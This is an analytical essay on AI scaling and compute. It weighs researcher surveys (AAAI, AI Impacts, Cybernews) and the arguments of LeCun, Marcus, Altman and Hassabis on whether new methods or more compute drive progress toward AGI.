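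AI systems that do research also need compute. When a company uses AI for some of its staff's work, that work takes inference compute, and more chips let the company run more copies or let each copy think for longer. AI 2027 projects that a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent system on 6 percent of its compute. If research is automated in this way, more compute would still produce more capable AI, but much of it would be used to run AI systems that look for better methods. Progress would then track a company's total compute more closely, and its training compute less closely, than it does now.

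How far this can go depends on how much computing the experiments need. If thousands of AI researchers propose ideas faster than the company can test them, the supply of chips will again limit the rate of progress. METR saw no evidence that limits on training compute, experiments, algorithms or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in that assessment, which changed several times as its staff received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

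## What AI researchers believe about scaling

Much of the best evidence about compute is private, so people often look to what AI researchers think. They most often quote a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published in March 2025. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76 percent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The question covered only current approaches and one very distant goal, so the result doesn't show whether researchers expect more compute to keep producing more capable AI as methods change.

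### What a "no" means

The AAAI (2025) survey had 475 respondents. About two thirds worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research, and about a fifth of all respondents were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly more than 55 percent chose reasoning, and 31 percent chose embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world). If the share who answered the AGI questions was in that range, the 76 percent figure is based on roughly 150 to 260 people, probably those most interested in the subject.

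Current systems plan poorly over long periods, can't keep learning after training, and lack a memory for particular events, according to the accompanying report by 24 researchers. Among respondents who answered the questions on reasoning, 62 percent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning they use explicit rules and logic.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, separates two questions that the AAAI survey combined, whether scaling will keep making AI more capable and whether the result will ever amount to general intelligence. Researchers who expect language models to improve for another ten years and then stop short of AGI would have answered "unlikely", and so would researchers who expect somebody to find a better method next year and run it on the same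 chips. Both groups accept the compute-to-capability relation, and the second group also accepts the compute bet. The answer is evidence against the relation only when it comes from researchers who think more compute will stop helping regardless of the method.

It is also unclear what respondents counted as a current approach, since the first reasoning models appeared while the AAAI panel was working. Anyone who meant only pretraining would count the industry's move to RL as a change of approach, so the progress since then doesn't show that they were wrong.

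### Newer surveys

A small survey from October 2026 shows that researchers can doubt current methods and still expect rapid progress. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published work on AI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report. Of these, 52.4 percent said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2 percent said current methods might be enough, and 19.4 percent said they are enough. But 66 percent thought AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. Because these two majorities total more than 118 percent, at least 18 percent of respondents must think the breakthrough has already happened or will happen within five years.

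The AAAI and Cybernews surveys asked different people different questions, so the difference between their results, 76 percent and 52 percent, doesn't show that opinion changed. Cybernews's sample of 103 would also have a margin of error of about ten percentage points even if the respondents had been picked at random.

The research project AI Impacts has repeated its questions since 2016, which makes its surveys better for following changes in opinion. It asks when there will be a 50 percent chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The numbers of respondents come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* and the dates from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report:

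| Year of survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

The forecast date hardly changed over six years, then moved 17 years earlier over the next two. Most of that shift happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. Only about 10 percent of the people invited in 2024 replied, which may have biased the results. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues checked the 2023 survey for this kind of bias in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and found that most groups had responded at similar rates.

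The wording of a survey question can change the answer by half a century. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when all occupations could be automated, the forecast was 2098, 56 years later than the date for all tasks. Yet if machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they could presumably do every job. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. This is a reason not to rely heavily on any single survey percentage, including AAAI's.

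Each month, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys superforecasters and experts such as computer scientists and economists. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050. That is far later than most of Cybernews's respondents expected, but the panel used a stricter definition. Its AGI has to outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a person.

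None of these results measures what researchers think about compute itself. A survey could ask them to suppose that developers will have 100 times as much compute in ten years and can use it with any method found by then. It could then ask how much better the best AI systems would be than if compute had stayed the same. Someone who is sure that language models are a dead end might still answer "much better", because developers could use the extra compute for other methods.

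### LeCun and the search for world models

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, left Meta in 2025 after years as its chief AI scientist and founded AMI Labs. That February he had said that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI, according to Fortune (2025). (LLMs are large language models.)

LeCun thinks language models lack a world model, which predicts the results of a system's actions. His design, JEPA, compresses what it observes into a more abstract description that leaves out unimportant details, then makes predictions using that description rather than predicting tokens or individual pixels. He wants to combine it with a second system that acts and learns from the consequences. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 followed commands to move objects it had never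 seen. Planning with such models still works only for fairly short, specific tasks. AMI Labs hopes to extend it to tasks like breaking a business goal into steps.

LeCun's disagreement is about the method. JEPA also has to learn from a great deal of data, and nothing in his argument implies that it would stop improving with more compute. His view, like Sutton's, is a risk to the bet on compute mainly because language models could stall before a replacement is ready.

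Most of the other new companies that Transformer describes are working on world models or RL, some without any human-made training data. Those pursuing pure RL think, like Sutton, that imitating people is the weak point of language models. But learning from experience hasn't yet made AI learn efficiently. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. A learner driver in Florida must complete 50 hours of supervised driving, which is about 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour, or less than a hundred-thousandth of Waymo's real mileage. If the new RL companies are right about the method but can't close this gap, they too will need enormous amounts of compute.

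People who stayed at the large laboratories also think something is missing. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that AGI might need "one or two more breakthroughs" (Fortune, 2026). He listed learning from a few examples, continual learning, and better reasoning, planning and long-term memory, which is close to the AAAI panel's list. Google DeepMind was also working on world models while it continued to scale up language models.

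### Marcus and explicit rules

Gary Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit rules and models of the world, an approach known as neurosymbolic AI. Each part would make up for a weakness in the other. AAAI describes the reasoning of language models as plausible but without guarantees, whereas a program that follows the rules of logic can guarantee that its conclusions follow from its premises. But such a program contains only the knowledge that people have written down for it. In the 1970s, researchers built a diagnostic tool by turning doctors' knowledge of bacterial infections into hundreds of if-then rules, which left out everything the doctors couldn't put into words. In a combined system, a neural network could supply ideas and a rule-based program could check them.

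The AAAI respondents who thought that human-level reasoning would need a large symbolic component would probably agree with much of this. But the two approaches are now harder to tell apart, because language models write and run programs, which follow exact rules. Marcus could count this as a step towards his kind of system, though a supporter of scaling could answer that developers achieved it by training large neural networks further.

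In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* (March 2026), Marcus also called AI data centres a bad bargain because the case for scaling as a road to AGI was "steadily crumbling". The need for a new method doesn't imply that data centres are a bad bargain. A neurosymbolic system would still contain a neural network, which takes compute to train, and rule-based programs can also use a lot of compute, as the chess program that beat Kasparov did.

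Marcus has a better argument about the scaling laws. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he considers them observations, like Moore's law, rather than properties of the universe. He is right, and this is a good reason not to extend the curves indefinitely. But Moore's law, as Ord describes it, also shows how a bet on compute can succeed. Marcus's further claim that the trend has already begun to fade fits poorly with the pretraining losses and ECI scores of 2026.

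### Altman's two remarks

Marcus's article responded to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman had said, "I bet there is another new architecture to find", and predicted that it would be as big an improvement as the transformer was over the LSTM. He suggested using AI to help find it. Marcus took this as a retreat from Altman's claim, 14 months earlier, that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

In June 2026 Altman told an audience at Stanford that betting against the scaling of language models felt "quite misguided", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. He argued that researchers who were too sure of what scaling couldn't do had held the field back. As evidence, he cited an OpenAI model's recent disproof of a mathematical conjecture that capable people had long failed to resolve. He accepted that world models matter for robotics and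 said language models "seem much worse than people" on very long tasks requiring judgement.

The two remarks are compatible. Altman can expect someone to find a better architecture without thinking that language models have stopped improving or that AGI requires one. His comparison also favours compute, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, and another improvement like that would make OpenAI's chips more valuable. So Altman accepts the relation and the bet, but expects the method to change. However, his June admission about long tasks fits poorly with his old claim to know how to build AGI.

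Altman and some sceptics disagree about whether people or AI will find the next method. The strongest sceptical view that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes is that current systems can't reach AGI or invent an architecture that could. If so, more compute could still improve today's models, but using it to run more AI systems as researchers wouldn't help find the next method, which people would have to discover themselves, as they did the transformer.

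### What insiders know and what they stand to gain

In June, Altman had evidence that his critics lacked, because OpenAI didn't publish its pretraining losses until November. Surveys also tend to miss the people who know most about unpublished results. For its survey, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal, where the leading companies now publish less. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably under-represents people who work at those companies, as Portfolio notes.

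The same people have strong reasons to sound confident. Fortune points out that predictions that AGI is near help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on computing hardware. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said he was "basically 70 to 80%" of the way to AGI, just as his company was reported to have finished pretraining a model called Spud.

Sceptics have interests too. LeCun needs investors who believe that language models will fall short. Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI study, works at IBM, which does research on combining neural networks with structured reasoning, as its *Beyond big models* recommends. Many academics can't afford to train models at the largest scale, so they have more to contribute if progress depends on new ideas. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to statements that go against the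 speaker's interests. Altman's remark about long tasks and Hassabis's list of gaps both go against what their companies would like investors to hear.

### How earlier predictions turned out

People who set limits on deep learning have often been wrong. *The case for AGI by 2030* says that developers overcame many of deep learning's supposed limitations within a couple of years, and that even LeCun had come to expect AGI in "several years". Experts without a strong commitment to either side have also been too cautious. In the survey of April and May 2026, the expert panel predicted the longest software task, on METR's measure, that AI would complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from the record of 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

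Confident predictions of AGI have a weaker record than predictions of continued progress. Marcus says people have been telling him for a quarter of a century that they would solve the remaining problems next year. In early 2025 Amodei said that AGI could arrive as early as 2026, but in October 2026 only 22 percent of the researchers Cybernews surveyed thought it existed. Amodei was describing a possibility rather than making a firm prediction, and whether AGI exists depends on how it is defined.

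We also can't judge whose AGI forecasts to believe by how well they predict the next year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. Both groups predicted the year's results about equally well, and the later group's slightly better accuracy could easily be chance. People can agree on how much next year's models will improve but disagree about how much improvement AGI requires, so their AGI dates can differ by decades.
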